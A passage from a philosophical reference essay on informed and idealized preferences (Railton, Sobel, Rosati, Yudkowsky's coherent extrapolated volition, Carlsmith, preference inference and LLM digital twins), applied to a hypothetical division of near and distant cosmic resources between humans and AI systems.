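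This would change the dispute over galaxies. A desire for ever more galaxies looks much like an expensive taste, or like the monument. If so, raising *w* from 1 to 1,000 would not strengthen humans' claim, because none of the extra points would be urgent. But the AI systems' desire to fill the cosmos would not be urgent either, so neither side could claim the distant resources just because it wants them.

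One could then treat galaxies as wealth, which is useful for almost any purpose, and give humans and AI systems each half of the near resources and half of the distant ones. If they were free to trade, humans who valued the distant resources at 1 point would exchange their half for the AI systems' half of the near ones, which would recreate the original division. An objective standard can set the starting shares, but once people may trade, their actual preferences, including mistaken ones, affect the final shares.

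### Why some philosophers prefer a list

Lists also appeal to people who think that better information cannot repair every preference. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* describes how Arneson gave up preference satisfaction as his account of welfare in the late 1990s, partly because of *adaptive preferences*. People in extreme poverty or slavery may learn to want very little. Full information would restore the ambitions of some, but others might be so badly damaged that they would still endorse their small wants. A theory based on informed preferences implies that these people are doing well once they get the little they ask for. Humans who had spent generations as comfortable dependants on a small part of the Earth might also want nothing more, even if someone told them everything about the rest.

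Voorhoeve, in *Equal Opportunity, Equality, and Responsibility*, argues that measuring welfare by preferences is also difficult because people care about which preferences they have. Someone may want to be a successful artist and also want to have an artist's tastes. Measuring her welfare by the preferences she will have later ignores her present view of what she should become, while using her present preferences ignores her later view of her own interests. Voorhoeve instead proposes a list of goods that people with many different ideas of a good life can recognize as valuable.

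Arneson went further and argued that something can be good for a person even if she denies it. In his example, Samantha writes an excellent poem but thinks it worthless because she has accepted a silly theory of art. He holds that the poem still makes her life better. *Conditional Objectivism* objects that this view makes it hard to explain why the state should not force good things on people. It proposes that an item on the list should benefit a person only if she would not rationally reject it after reflection. This limit seems sensible, but it means that informed preferences can exclude items from the list that was meant to replace them.

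### Resources nobody knows how to use

A list works best for things whose uses people already understand. A list written in 1930 could have included minerals, but it would have given the owners of uranium ore no reason to keep their ore. Scanlon says that any list must be defended in terms of the needs and interests of the people it covers, and people can't identify an interest in a use that no one has thought of yet.

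Listing something physical instead, such as energy, which almost every use needs, would still require weights. In his 1982 essay, Rawls left aside the general problem of how to weigh different primary goods against each other. If the weights followed energy output, the Sun would count for no more than any similar star, and the Earth for almost nothing. Humans could lose the Earth, receive one extra star in return and have no complaint under that standard.

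Rawls's account of why primary goods matter is a better starting point. He argues that people have a fundamental interest in being able to decide what they want from life and to revise that decision. This could support a claim to keep some distant resources even while nobody knows what they are good for, because people who give all of them away can't use them if they later change their minds. This argument doesn't depend on any estimate of *w*. Scanlon similarly thinks that arguments about justice have to take into account our lack of full knowledge, and that just institutions should provide good conditions for developing preferences.

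However, an interest in being able to change one's mind does not determine how much to keep, and how much would be enough still depends on *w*. Rawls could also rely on citizens being partly alike, since they need much the same liberties and income whatever they believe. Humans and AI systems may both need energy and security, but an AI system might have no use for education or self-respect as people know them, and it might need things that are on no human list.

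## How far should idealization go, and does it give one answer?

A list of shared human interests does not determine how much of the distant resources people should keep. That still depends on *w*, the value people would put on those resources if their preferences were improved in some way. Improving a preference can mean learning one fact about galaxies or growing a mind larger than the solar system, and there is no reason to expect both to give the same *w*.

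### Five steps away from the present person

Suppose Nell values the near resources at 100 points and the distant ones at 1. (The applications to galaxies below are this reference's own.) Someone could try to improve her preferences in five ways, each more drastic than the last.

The mildest idealization is to *correct Nell's factual errors*. If she would love to live much longer and learns that a galaxy's energy might power her mind, her *w* goes up. Nothing else about her has to change, and she can see for herself why the fact matters to something she already wanted.

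The next step is to *remove inconsistencies*. In a 2021 essay on idealized values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a woman who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She could keep paying to swap tickets forever, so she must give up one of these preferences, but the need for consistency doesn't determine which. Nell might likewise prefer the Earth to a thousand galaxies, a thousand galaxies to a million more years of life, and a million more years of life to the Earth. If she stops preferring the Earth to the galaxies, she has a large claim to distant resources. If she gives up either of the other preferences, she still prefers the Earth to the galaxies. She remains recognizably Nell whichever preference she gives up.

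*Adding experience of the new goods* goes further. Nell might spend some years in a mind that uses enormous amounts of energy and come back wanting more of it than any description could have made her want. She might also come back no longer wanting it. This step can give her a taste she hadn't yet formed, but it may also change the tastes she already has, even though she keeps her memories. Carlsmith imagines people who try a bliss machine and afterwards regard time in it as the highest good. They would say they had discovered how good it was, though their friends might say they were addicted.

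*Moral reflection* can raise or lower Nell's claim. She might come to want galaxies full of happy people, which would raise it, or to care about the AI systems on the other side of the bargain, which would lower it. She may also reject convictions she now considers central to who she is.

The last step is to *enlarge her mind*, with more memory, more intelligence and perhaps new senses. After that, *w* could be almost anything, and the present Nell could not check it. Little connects her to the result except that it grew out of her. Carlsmith asks if an owner deciding whether to put down an old dog should consult a vastly enhanced version of the dog. Most owners would surely say no, and he finds it hard to say why humans should be different.

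Correcting every error would require *full information*, and Carlsmith points out that no ordinary human brain could hold all the relevant facts. A being that held them would be more like a god than like Nell after a course in astronomy. So even the first step, if completed, requires enlarging the mind.

### An adviser rather than a replacement

The philosopher Peter Railton uses a greatly improved self to define what is good for a person, without simply adopting that self's wants. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he imagines a person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and calls the result A+. He defines what is good for A as what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's position.

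His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find drinking clear liquids instead. After weighing all this, he would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids.

Railton introduced the adviser because A+ may want different things for himself than he would want for A. For example, A+ has no use for more information because he already has all of it, but A might need information badly. Similarly, an enlarged Nell might need a whole galaxy just to keep thinking, but that need gives the present Nell no claim to one. As an adviser, the enlarged Nell would have to consider what she would want if she became a retired bus driver again. This could lower *w* a lot.

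The adviser must also allow for what Nell is like, much as Arneson's second-best preferences allow for a friend's stubborn tastes. But for Railton, a person's ability to acquire new tastes also matters, so the adviser might still want Nell to want galaxies if she could learn to enjoy them.

Railton admits that the adviser may be unable to set his own desires aside, and compares this to a measuring instrument that disturbs what it measures. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, raises a worse possibility: the adviser might find his ordinary self so pathetic that he would wish him dead. An adviser with this attitude would not support his ordinary self's claim to even one star. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that reconstructs Sobel's argument, dismisses this worry as reading human feelings into an ideal judge. That seems too quick, since the judge is supposed to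 be an improved human.

Even a kind adviser may fail to persuade. Much as Griffin does, the philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) illustrates the problem with the example of someone who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser would need empathy to understand how this affects them, but if the person herself lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants.

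Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals are part of what motivates them. A tactless person who wishes she were kinder has a reason to listen to a kinder adviser. This reply works only for people who already have the ideal, and Nell may have no wish to become someone who wants galaxies.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, puts a tighter limit on the adviser. The adviser should not want Nell to have a desire that would be irrational for her, and whether a desire is rational depends on how she could come to have it. So the adviser can reasonably want her to desire only what it could support with information it could reliably convey to her. An adviser with a mind so enlarged that its reasons made no sense to Nell could recommend little to her.

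### Coherent extrapolated volition

Railton's adviser speaks for one person. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to all of humanity to work out what goal to give an extremely powerful AI. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his *volition*.

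The AI would work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Being more the people we wished we were involves moral reflection. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, the AI should not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. Growing up together matters because people change through living and arguing with each other in ways they would not in isolation.

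Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to give messy results and proposed three ways to measure this. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to her present self. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is, and *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself. He proposed that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes converge and support each other. If it cannot predict where humanity's wishes would lead, it should leave the options open and wait for people to decide.

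Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition weighs preferences by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people hold them, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

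The cheesecake example suggests a plausible rule for a compact if we replace cheesecake with galaxies. An 80% chance that people will one day value galaxies enormously is a good reason not to sign them all away, even though it is a poor reason to settle them now.

However, Yudkowsky designed his proposal to guide an AI that acts for humans, not to settle a claim against an AI that wants the same things for itself. In his setting, waiting for humanity to decide deprives no other party of anything. In a division, the AI systems cannot use any galaxy held for a decision that humans have not made, and his rule gives no way to determine how long they should have to wait. The proposal was also provisional. Yudkowsky meant the AI to use the extrapolated wish to learn what humanity would like to replace it with, and he added that he might scrap the whole idea within a year.

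### Can one mind compare lives it has to live separately?

To judge what a galaxy is worth to Nell, an adviser would have to compare the lives she could lead with and without it. Rosati and David Sobel both doubt that anyone could do this. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) describes the attractive idea of a bird's-eye view, from which a person could see what each of her possible lives would be like and then choose.

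Sobel considers how an adviser could reach such a view. An adviser that only hears descriptions of the lives may miss what someone learns only by living them. If it instead lives them in sequence and remembers them all, its memories will distort its experience of the later ones. A mortal woman may treasure each spring partly because she has known nothing else and will not see many more. Someone who remembers a million years of life on a galaxy's energy could not experience spring as she does.

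The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. It would then remember many verdicts, each formed by a different sort of person. To decide which verdicts to trust, it would need a point of view of its own, and it is unclear where that would come from.

Rosati reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, which Norlin explains with ice cream flavours. Someone who picks liquorice over peach has the same tastes afterwards, but someone who chooses between a life of close attention to others and one of stubborn obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser able to appreciate both lives fully would have to be so changeable that it might have no personality left to prefer either.

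Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. *Against utilitarianism* objects that Sobel's argument works only if the adviser is never allowed to make a mistake, a standard that no theory of value could meet. It also describes a 2006 thesis in which Stephen Campbell argues that an adviser could rank lives by comparing them in pairs, and that the ranking could be accurate without being precise.

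Approximate rankings are often good enough for a division. If an adviser could say only that *w* was between 5 and 80, the near resources alone would still be worth more than half of the total to humans. But Sobel's deeper worry is bias. Murphy (1999) quotes his view that the limits removed by full information are a large part of what lets people value things as they do. If Sobel is right, an adviser without those limits might misjudge the short life every time, and tolerating imprecision would not fix that.

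### Experiences nobody can price beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related problem about people who have not yet made the choice. In a 2014 book, she calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and say it is wonderful, but becoming vampires has changed what they care about. You can't know beforehand what it would be like, so Paul argues that you cannot choose in the usual way, by comparing how much you would value each future.

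Running one's mind on the energy of a galaxy would surely be transformative in this sense. If so, Nell might be unable to assign it a numerical value even after a perfect briefing.

A common reply is that people can ask those who have already had the experience, as many do before having children. Paul thinks that someone who relies only on their reports ignores her own perspective on a very personal choice. Nobody yet knows from experience what having galaxies is like. The closest available source might be an AI system, but it would never have been human and would want to keep the galaxies for itself.

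A more useful reply is that people want many things besides experiences. Nell may want to see her great-grandchildren grow old even if she has no idea how it feels to be 300. Facts about what would keep her alive are directly relevant to that want, so she can judge the value of part of what a galaxy offers, even if she can't judge the value of all of it.

Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to find out what their lives would become. Nell can answer that question today. If she says yes, she has a reason to keep enough distant resources to try the new life, though she probably wouldn't need nearly half of all the galaxies to do so.

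### Why correct anyone's preferences at all?

David Enoch asked in 2005 why a theory that bases value on people's attitudes should first improve those attitudes. In a passage that *Against utilitarianism* quotes, he compares them to a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and you would have no reason to check. Similarly, if a galaxy is valuable to Nell only because she wants it, it is unclear why what she wants after a seminar should count for more than what she wanted before it.

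There is a good answer for factual errors. Fred wants the diamond, and it is in box B whatever he believes. Correcting him gives him a true belief about the boxes, without assuming any further fact about what he ought to want. The same is true of Nell's desire for a longer life once she asks what would extend it.

The answer is weaker for moral reflection. If some moral truths do not depend on what anyone wants, reflection may help Nell find them, but then the claim should rest on those truths rather than on her wants. If there are no such truths, reflection changes her wants without bringing them closer to a correct standard.

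Railton has a partial reply, since he doesn't think the adviser's opinion makes anything good. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, and the adviser, like a thermometer, only registers that they are good for him. This is convincing for dehydration, but less so when the facts about Nell would allow her to develop several different tastes and don't favour any of them.

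### Who chooses the procedure?

If we still want the later steps, someone has to say how Nell should reflect, for how long, with whom, and how much her gut feelings should count against a neat theory. Carlsmith examines three ways to settle this and finds problems with all of them.

If facts cannot tell Nell what to want, it is hard to see how they could tell her whether to trust a simple principle or a strong intuition. Scientists prefer simple theories partly because these have often turned out to be true, but that is no reason to prefer a simple theory of what to want if there is no truth about what to want.

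Nell's present views might settle which method of reflection to use, but she may be as torn about that as she is about galaxies, and most people have no plan for working out their values. Relying on her present views would also protect her opinions about reflection from criticism, while everything else she cares about could be thrown out. If her favourite method implied that she should stop loving the Earth, she might reasonably conclude that something was wrong with the method.

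Nell's improved views might settle the question, but we would first need to know how to improve them. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting system to choose one by the best voting system. Requiring the improved Nell to approve of the procedure that produced her doesn't help much, because someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would also approve of the brainwashing, since it led to more paperclips.

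Any stopping point also looks arbitrary. Ten copies of Nell could think for a thousand years and check each other's work, but a hundred copies could check more of it.

Carlsmith takes seriously the reply that different idealization procedures may mostly agree, and that some vagueness is tolerable. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would devote its resources to eating bricks. This reply is stronger for a division than for a full theory of value, because the proportional share hardly changes as *w* varies below 100, or as it varies between 1,000 and 10,000. Disagreement matters more when reasonable procedures differ on whether *w* is well below 100 or far above it.

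Even if different idealization procedures agreed, the problem of alienation would remain. Carlsmith's enhanced self, who wants light flowing among tiny mirrors, also warns him that a world of happy puppies would be a ridiculously severe mistake. The present Carlsmith can see the appeal of the puppies, and he cannot tell whether his enhanced self has understood something precious or has turned into something else.

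This is a particular problem for claims against AI systems. If humans demanded a galaxy for the mirrors, and an AI system wanted it for some equally baffling purpose, people alive now would have little reason to care who got it. The human claim would depend entirely on one of the two minds having once been human.

Carlsmith thinks people can still consult their possible selves as advisers, but have to choose for themselves which ones to trust, and that this choice partly creates their values rather than discovering them. If he is right, there is no value of *w* based on deep reflection for a judge to find until people have made such choices.

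### One person with two fair shares

Suppose Nell has learned the facts and now plans to spend ten years reading and arguing about what makes a life complete, and a thousand years in a mind that uses far more energy than a brain. She can do either first.

If she starts with the arguments, she comes to believe that a good life needs an ending. She then enters the larger mind as a visitor, enjoys it and is content to leave, so her *w* is 50. If she starts with the larger mind, she grows used to having centuries ahead of her. When she then hears the arguments for endings, they sound to her like consolations for people who had no choice, so her *w* is 1,000.

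Assume that everyone else would respond as she does, so that her valuation can stand in for humanity's.

| What Nell does first | *w* | Worth of the near resources alone | Part of the distant resources humans also need | What the AI systems keep, by their own valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 50 | 67% | none | 99% |
| Larger mind | 1,000 | 9% | 45% | 54% |

Both versions of Nell end up having heard the same arguments and had the same experience, and neither can point to an error the other made. Each would recommend her own order. So one person has two different fair shares, and whoever chooses the order decides what happens to 45% of the distant resources.

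Railton saw this danger and suggested that one might reach the views of A+ through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly predictable effect on what A wants. But this requires that the order of the changes not matter, which he called a big "if". He also hoped that people who came to share all their beliefs would also share most of their desires. The two versions of Nell share nearly all their beliefs about galaxies but differ over whether a life should end, so Railton's hope doesn't help unless one of them is wrong about a fact.

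Taking an average does not avoid the choice, because the result depends on how the judge averages. The average of 50 and 1,000 is 525, which would give humans about 40% of the distant resources. Averaging the two shares instead gives 22.5%. If the judge first scales each valuation so that everything together is worth 100 points, and then averages them, *w* is 164 and the share is about 20%. All three methods sound fair, but the largest share is about twice the smallest.

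### Stopping at the facts

Many of these difficulties come from the later steps, so it is attractive to stop after the first. Murphy suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Norlin thinks Rosati could perhaps accept an account based on everything a person is capable of knowing, because Rosati argues only against accounts that require the person to know everything about their options.

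Yudkowsky's rule for ordinary life could set the limit on idealization. He thinks a helpful friend should act on a guess about what you would want only if you would readily agree with it. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should not act on the guess. For a claim, this would mean counting only facts that someone could explain to Nell and that she would accept as relevant to something she already wants, so her share would never depend on a purpose she doesn't understand.

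An adviser that only corrects facts does not have to live several lives or design an ideal form of reflection. It also has something to track, which answers Enoch's question. Part of Paul's problem remains, because facts may leave out the value of experiences Nell cannot imagine.

However, Loeb (1995) objects that if only the science of a person's own day counts, what is good for her will depend implausibly on when she was born. In 1930 that rule would have left out nuclear fission. In a division between people and AI systems, it could leave out whatever only the AI systems had discovered, which is what people most need to know. It would be better to count facts that either party knows or could easily find out, provided that someone can explain them to people.

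It can also be hard to tell informing Nell from changing her. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A presentation about galaxies could likewise change Nell's aims even if every sentence in it were accurate. It helps to check whether Nell can say which of her existing aims a new fact serves. She passes if she says "It could keep me alive longer," but not if she says "I just see things differently now."

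The facts don't guarantee a single answer either. If Nell never had a settled view about what galaxies are worth, she could arrive at different values of *w* depending on which figure an accurate briefing gave first, much as random digits changed what students would pay for wine. But this is clearly not a deep disagreement about how to live, and an interviewer could at least look for the effect by changing the order and asking again.

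The bigger problem with correcting only factual errors is that it ignores moral growth. Yudkowsky was troubled that within living memory black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and he wondered which of our own practices will look as bad. Some people who defended those rules had few of their facts wrong, so better information alone might not have changed what they wanted very much. If a claim were based on today's values, any flaws in those values would affect the division.

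It could also be far too small. If Nell's *w* is 30 once she knows the facts, she has no complaint about receiving only the near resources, although a thousand years in a larger mind might have raised *w* to 1,000. But she would understand why her claim was that size, unlike a claim made in the name of either of her later selves.

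## Can anyone estimate what people would want if they understood?

If human claims follow informed preferences, someone has to work out those preferences while the people who hold them are still uninformed. The obvious evidence is what people say and do now, but a choice reflects a person's wants, beliefs and errors all at once. Someone who sells a galaxy cheaply may have no use for it, may not know what it is good for, or may have reasoned badly about facts she knew. (The applications to galaxies below are this reference's own.)

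### Love or money

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) illustrates the problem with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house. Bob can beat it only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding.

She may have called because she wants money and worked out from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may have called in order to lose, because she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win big, and judged from his confidence that he had the tens. In this hand the two wants are opposites, but each produces the same call when combined with a different way of guessing Bob's cards.

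Watching Alice play more hands would help. If she folds a winning hand when she knows what Bob holds, she is probably not after his money. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading her behaviour this way already requires many assumptions, presumably including that she wants the same thing from one hand to the next. It might also help to look at how she decides. If she weighs only the cards before calling, she wants money, and if she studies only Bob's manner, she wants Bob. To tell which she is doing, an observer would have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

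### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The general result models a person as a *reward function*, which scores actions by how much she wants them, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her reasoning, including her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and tries to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

A person's behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function. Whatever she does, and whatever we suppose she wants, some planner connects the two, even if that planner would produce the same behaviour whatever she wanted. More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. Whatever an AI then did on her behalf, she might have wants that made its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

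When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation of a person's behaviour by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. In another, she is perfectly rational and wants, at every moment, to do what she is doing. These explanations are short because they need little more than a description of her behaviour, and any explanation that fits must contain at least as much information as that description.

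A sensible explanation has to contain more, such as how strongly random digits affect the price a particular person will pay for wine and why the effect on chocolate is different. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, and their measure of simplicity depends somewhat on the choice of programming language.

An even more awkward consequence of the theorem is that a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite. If all the person's wants in any sensible explanation are reversed, and the planner is instructed to reverse them back before acting, the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer.

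### Assumptions that break the tie

Suppose Nell, from the previous section, sells her share of the distant resources for 1 point. At least three explanations fit the sale.

| What Nell might want | How she might decide | What would count against this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little beyond the Earth | She knows what galaxies can do and reasons well | She has never heard of their uses |
| A much longer life | She reasons well but does not know that a galaxy might power her mind | She turns down cheap and safe ways to live longer |
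| As many galaxies as possible | She always picks the option that serves her wants worst | People usually get at least some of what they are after |

The entry in the last row is an assumption about people in general, and observing Nell could not establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they specify which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish, but they do not share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

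The result therefore shows that every estimate of preferences includes assumptions that don't come from the data, and people can disagree about whether those assumptions are reasonable. It doesn't show that estimating preferences is hopeless.

A popular assumption in machine learning is that people choose better options more often and make mistakes at random. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many choices, but mistakes everyone makes in the same direction do not. If nobody has heard of a use for galaxies, everybody will sell them for too little, and a system that relied on this assumption would become increasingly confident that people don't want them.

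### Is there a rational person inside?

Economists face the same difficulty when a person's choices conflict. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others were given the mug and then asked what price they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Being given a mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as much, but we can't tell from this which figure is the mistake. Likewise, people might name a higher price for galaxies if they thought of them as already theirs.

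Many behavioural economists respond with *preference purification*. They attribute the conflict to errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker designed a version for a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the responses were slightly inconsistent. The doctor fits a model to the answers in which people misjudge probabilities and give too much weight to losses. She removes both biases from the model and chooses the treatment that it now ranks highest.

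Infante and colleagues object that this method assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how such an agent would think or where it would get its preferences. They imagine Joe, who is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner would make no mistakes in logic, but he might still want the cake more when it is at the front.

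They accept that some corrections are uncontroversial. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive tariff because the prices confused her, she has made a mistake. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, whose work they also discuss, rely on a similarly safe assumption about bets. Suppose that after several heads in a row, a gambler pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next toss is tails. If she only wants to make as much money as she can on average, she must think tails has at least a 60% chance. The coin is fair, so with correct beliefs she would pay at most 50 cents.

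This calculation works because hardly anyone disputes that the gambler wants more money. An estimate of *w* might depend on the assumption that people want to live for a million years, and many people would dispute that.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that correcting preferences does not require an inner agent. His example is a woman who cares about her health but binges on sugar and regrets it every time. He argues that we know enough about her to say what she would choose if she were rational. *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) answers that his example makes sense only if we assume an inner agent. The example is also easier than most, because we can tell from the woman's regret which of her conflicting wants she sides with.

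In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) offers a reply that concedes more. He doubts that people have ready-made "true preferences" and thinks they may weigh things up only when they have to choose. But he distinguishes what people want for its own sake from their judgments about how to get it, which can be mistaken. Yudkowsky's Fred made this kind of mistake when he wanted a diamond and asked for the wrong box.

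Bernheim would therefore ignore only choices that people made because they misunderstood what the options led to. If the remaining choices conflict, he does not try to resolve the conflict. For example, if someone accepts anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put, he concludes only that they value it at between $3 and $5. Thoma (2020) considers the criticism of the inner agent powerful but argues that an earlier version of this framework, by Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, withstands it.

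Nell's valuation of 1 point looks much like Fred's choice of box, so Bernheim's method would discard it. That would leave no figure, because nobody has made an informed choice about a galaxy. Where such choices are missing, Bernheim suggests predicting them from other evidence, such as how people expect to feel about an outcome. But people who know nothing about a galaxy's uses cannot have well-informed expectations about owning one. A range of estimates may also be too wide to settle how to divide the resources. If we knew only that *w* lay between 60 and 200, humans might need none of the distant resources for a proportional share, or a quarter of them.

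Bernheim agrees that even a perfect model of choice can leave wants undetermined. He imagines a family who accept the same model, in which people rule out options that fall below a threshold on one scale, then pick the remaining option that scores highest on a second. Norman thinks the first scale measures how good an option is and the second how noticeable it is. Norma thinks the reverse, and their daughter Felicity thinks both scales measure things people want. All three predict the same choices but disagree about what is good for people.

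Fanciullo notes that corrected preferences could still be the right thing to look for even though they are hard to discover. Because they are hard to discover, anyone who claims to have found them should be able to show some record of success. The nearest records come from medicine and from computer simulations of survey respondents.

### Relatives who speak for patients

Doctors often treat patients who can no longer say what they want. They usually ask a *surrogate*, such as a spouse or someone the patient named in advance, to make the decision the patient would have made.

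In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients who could still speak for themselves said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had talked to them about her wishes.

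So surrogates who had presumably known the patient for years were wrong about a third of the time, even though the questions usually had only a few possible answers. Part of the problem is that patients' own answers are not very firm. Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found in a 2014 review that in 17 of 24 studies, more than 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same over time, which still allows for considerable change. In a large 1994 study by Marion Danis and colleagues, 12% of patients answered "don't know" to every question, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

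The patients' answers may also have been uninformed. In 2009, Angelo Volandes and colleagues asked 200 older people what care they would want if they developed advanced dementia. Everyone heard a description of the disease, and a randomly chosen group also watched a two-minute video of a patient. Of those who heard only the description, 64% chose care aimed at comfort rather than at prolonging life, compared with 86% of those who also saw the video. Six weeks later, 29% of the description-only group had changed their minds, while 6% of the video group had.

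If the two groups were otherwise alike, about a fifth of the people in the first group would have answered differently after the video. A surrogate who correctly predicted every answer in that group would have been wrong about what that fifth would want after seeing the disease. The video may have influenced people by upsetting as well as informing them, but its viewers stuck to their answers.

### Predicting patients from statistics

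In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they want, and a computer would then predict an individual patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, sex and religion.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler had already tested a much cruder rule in 2007. It predicted that people want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will recover the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the situations they examined, this rule and the surrogates each matched about 78% of patients' hypothetical answers. The rule used no information about any particular patient, so accuracy at that level does not show that a predictor draws on anything specific to the patient.

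A more personal version may now be possible. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own writing and medical records to help surrogates and doctors. The model would still aim to predict what the patient would have decided with the knowledge she had, unless someone also gave it facts she lacked.

### Simulating named individuals

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave a language model each person's transcript and had it answer other surveys as that person would. They measured how closely the model's answers matched the person's real answers, then divided that by how closely the person reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

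On this scale, 1 means the simulation matched the person as well as she matched herself. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the simulations scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 0.66 on economic games. A model given only people's demographics scored 0.74 on the same survey, so the two-hour interview added only 0.09.

Many later tests use Twin-2K-500, a public data set of 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions, including 88 that researchers hold back for scoring. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports an average prediction accuracy of 71.7%. That is about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, which implies that they repeated about 82% of them.

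The second figure makes the simulation look closer to perfect than it is, because scores on this measure can exceed 100%. Suppose every question had a yes-or-no answer and each person gave her usual answer 90% of the time. Two rounds of her answers would then agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. A simulation that always gave her usual answer would match her 90% of the time, which is about 110% of her own consistency.

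A model can also have a low average error without distinguishing between individuals. If most people answer 4 on a five-point scale, for example, a model that always predicts 4 will be right for most of them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from their own writing, and found that the predictions often stayed close to the population's typical answers or to the model's own default. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) checks for this problem by examining how the errors vary with people's real answers. If a model's predictions are pulled towards the average, they will be too high for people with low scores and too low for people with high ones.

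Tianyi Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, in 19 studies of real people and their simulated counterparts. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers averaged only about 0.2, and the simulations varied less than the people did. Jia, Sharma and colleagues simulated members of a Dutch survey panel from their answers before 2023 and compared the results with the members' later answers (*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, 2026). The simulations came closer to the overall spread of opinion, especially on stable attributes and values, than to the opinions of individual members.

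This weakness may matter less for a single claim on behalf of all humanity, since errors about individuals can cancel out. But it could badly hurt a minority with linear preferences, such as the tenth of humanity who were owed about 5% of the distant resources in an earlier example. A model that assigned everyone the average person's preferences would fail to detect that minority.

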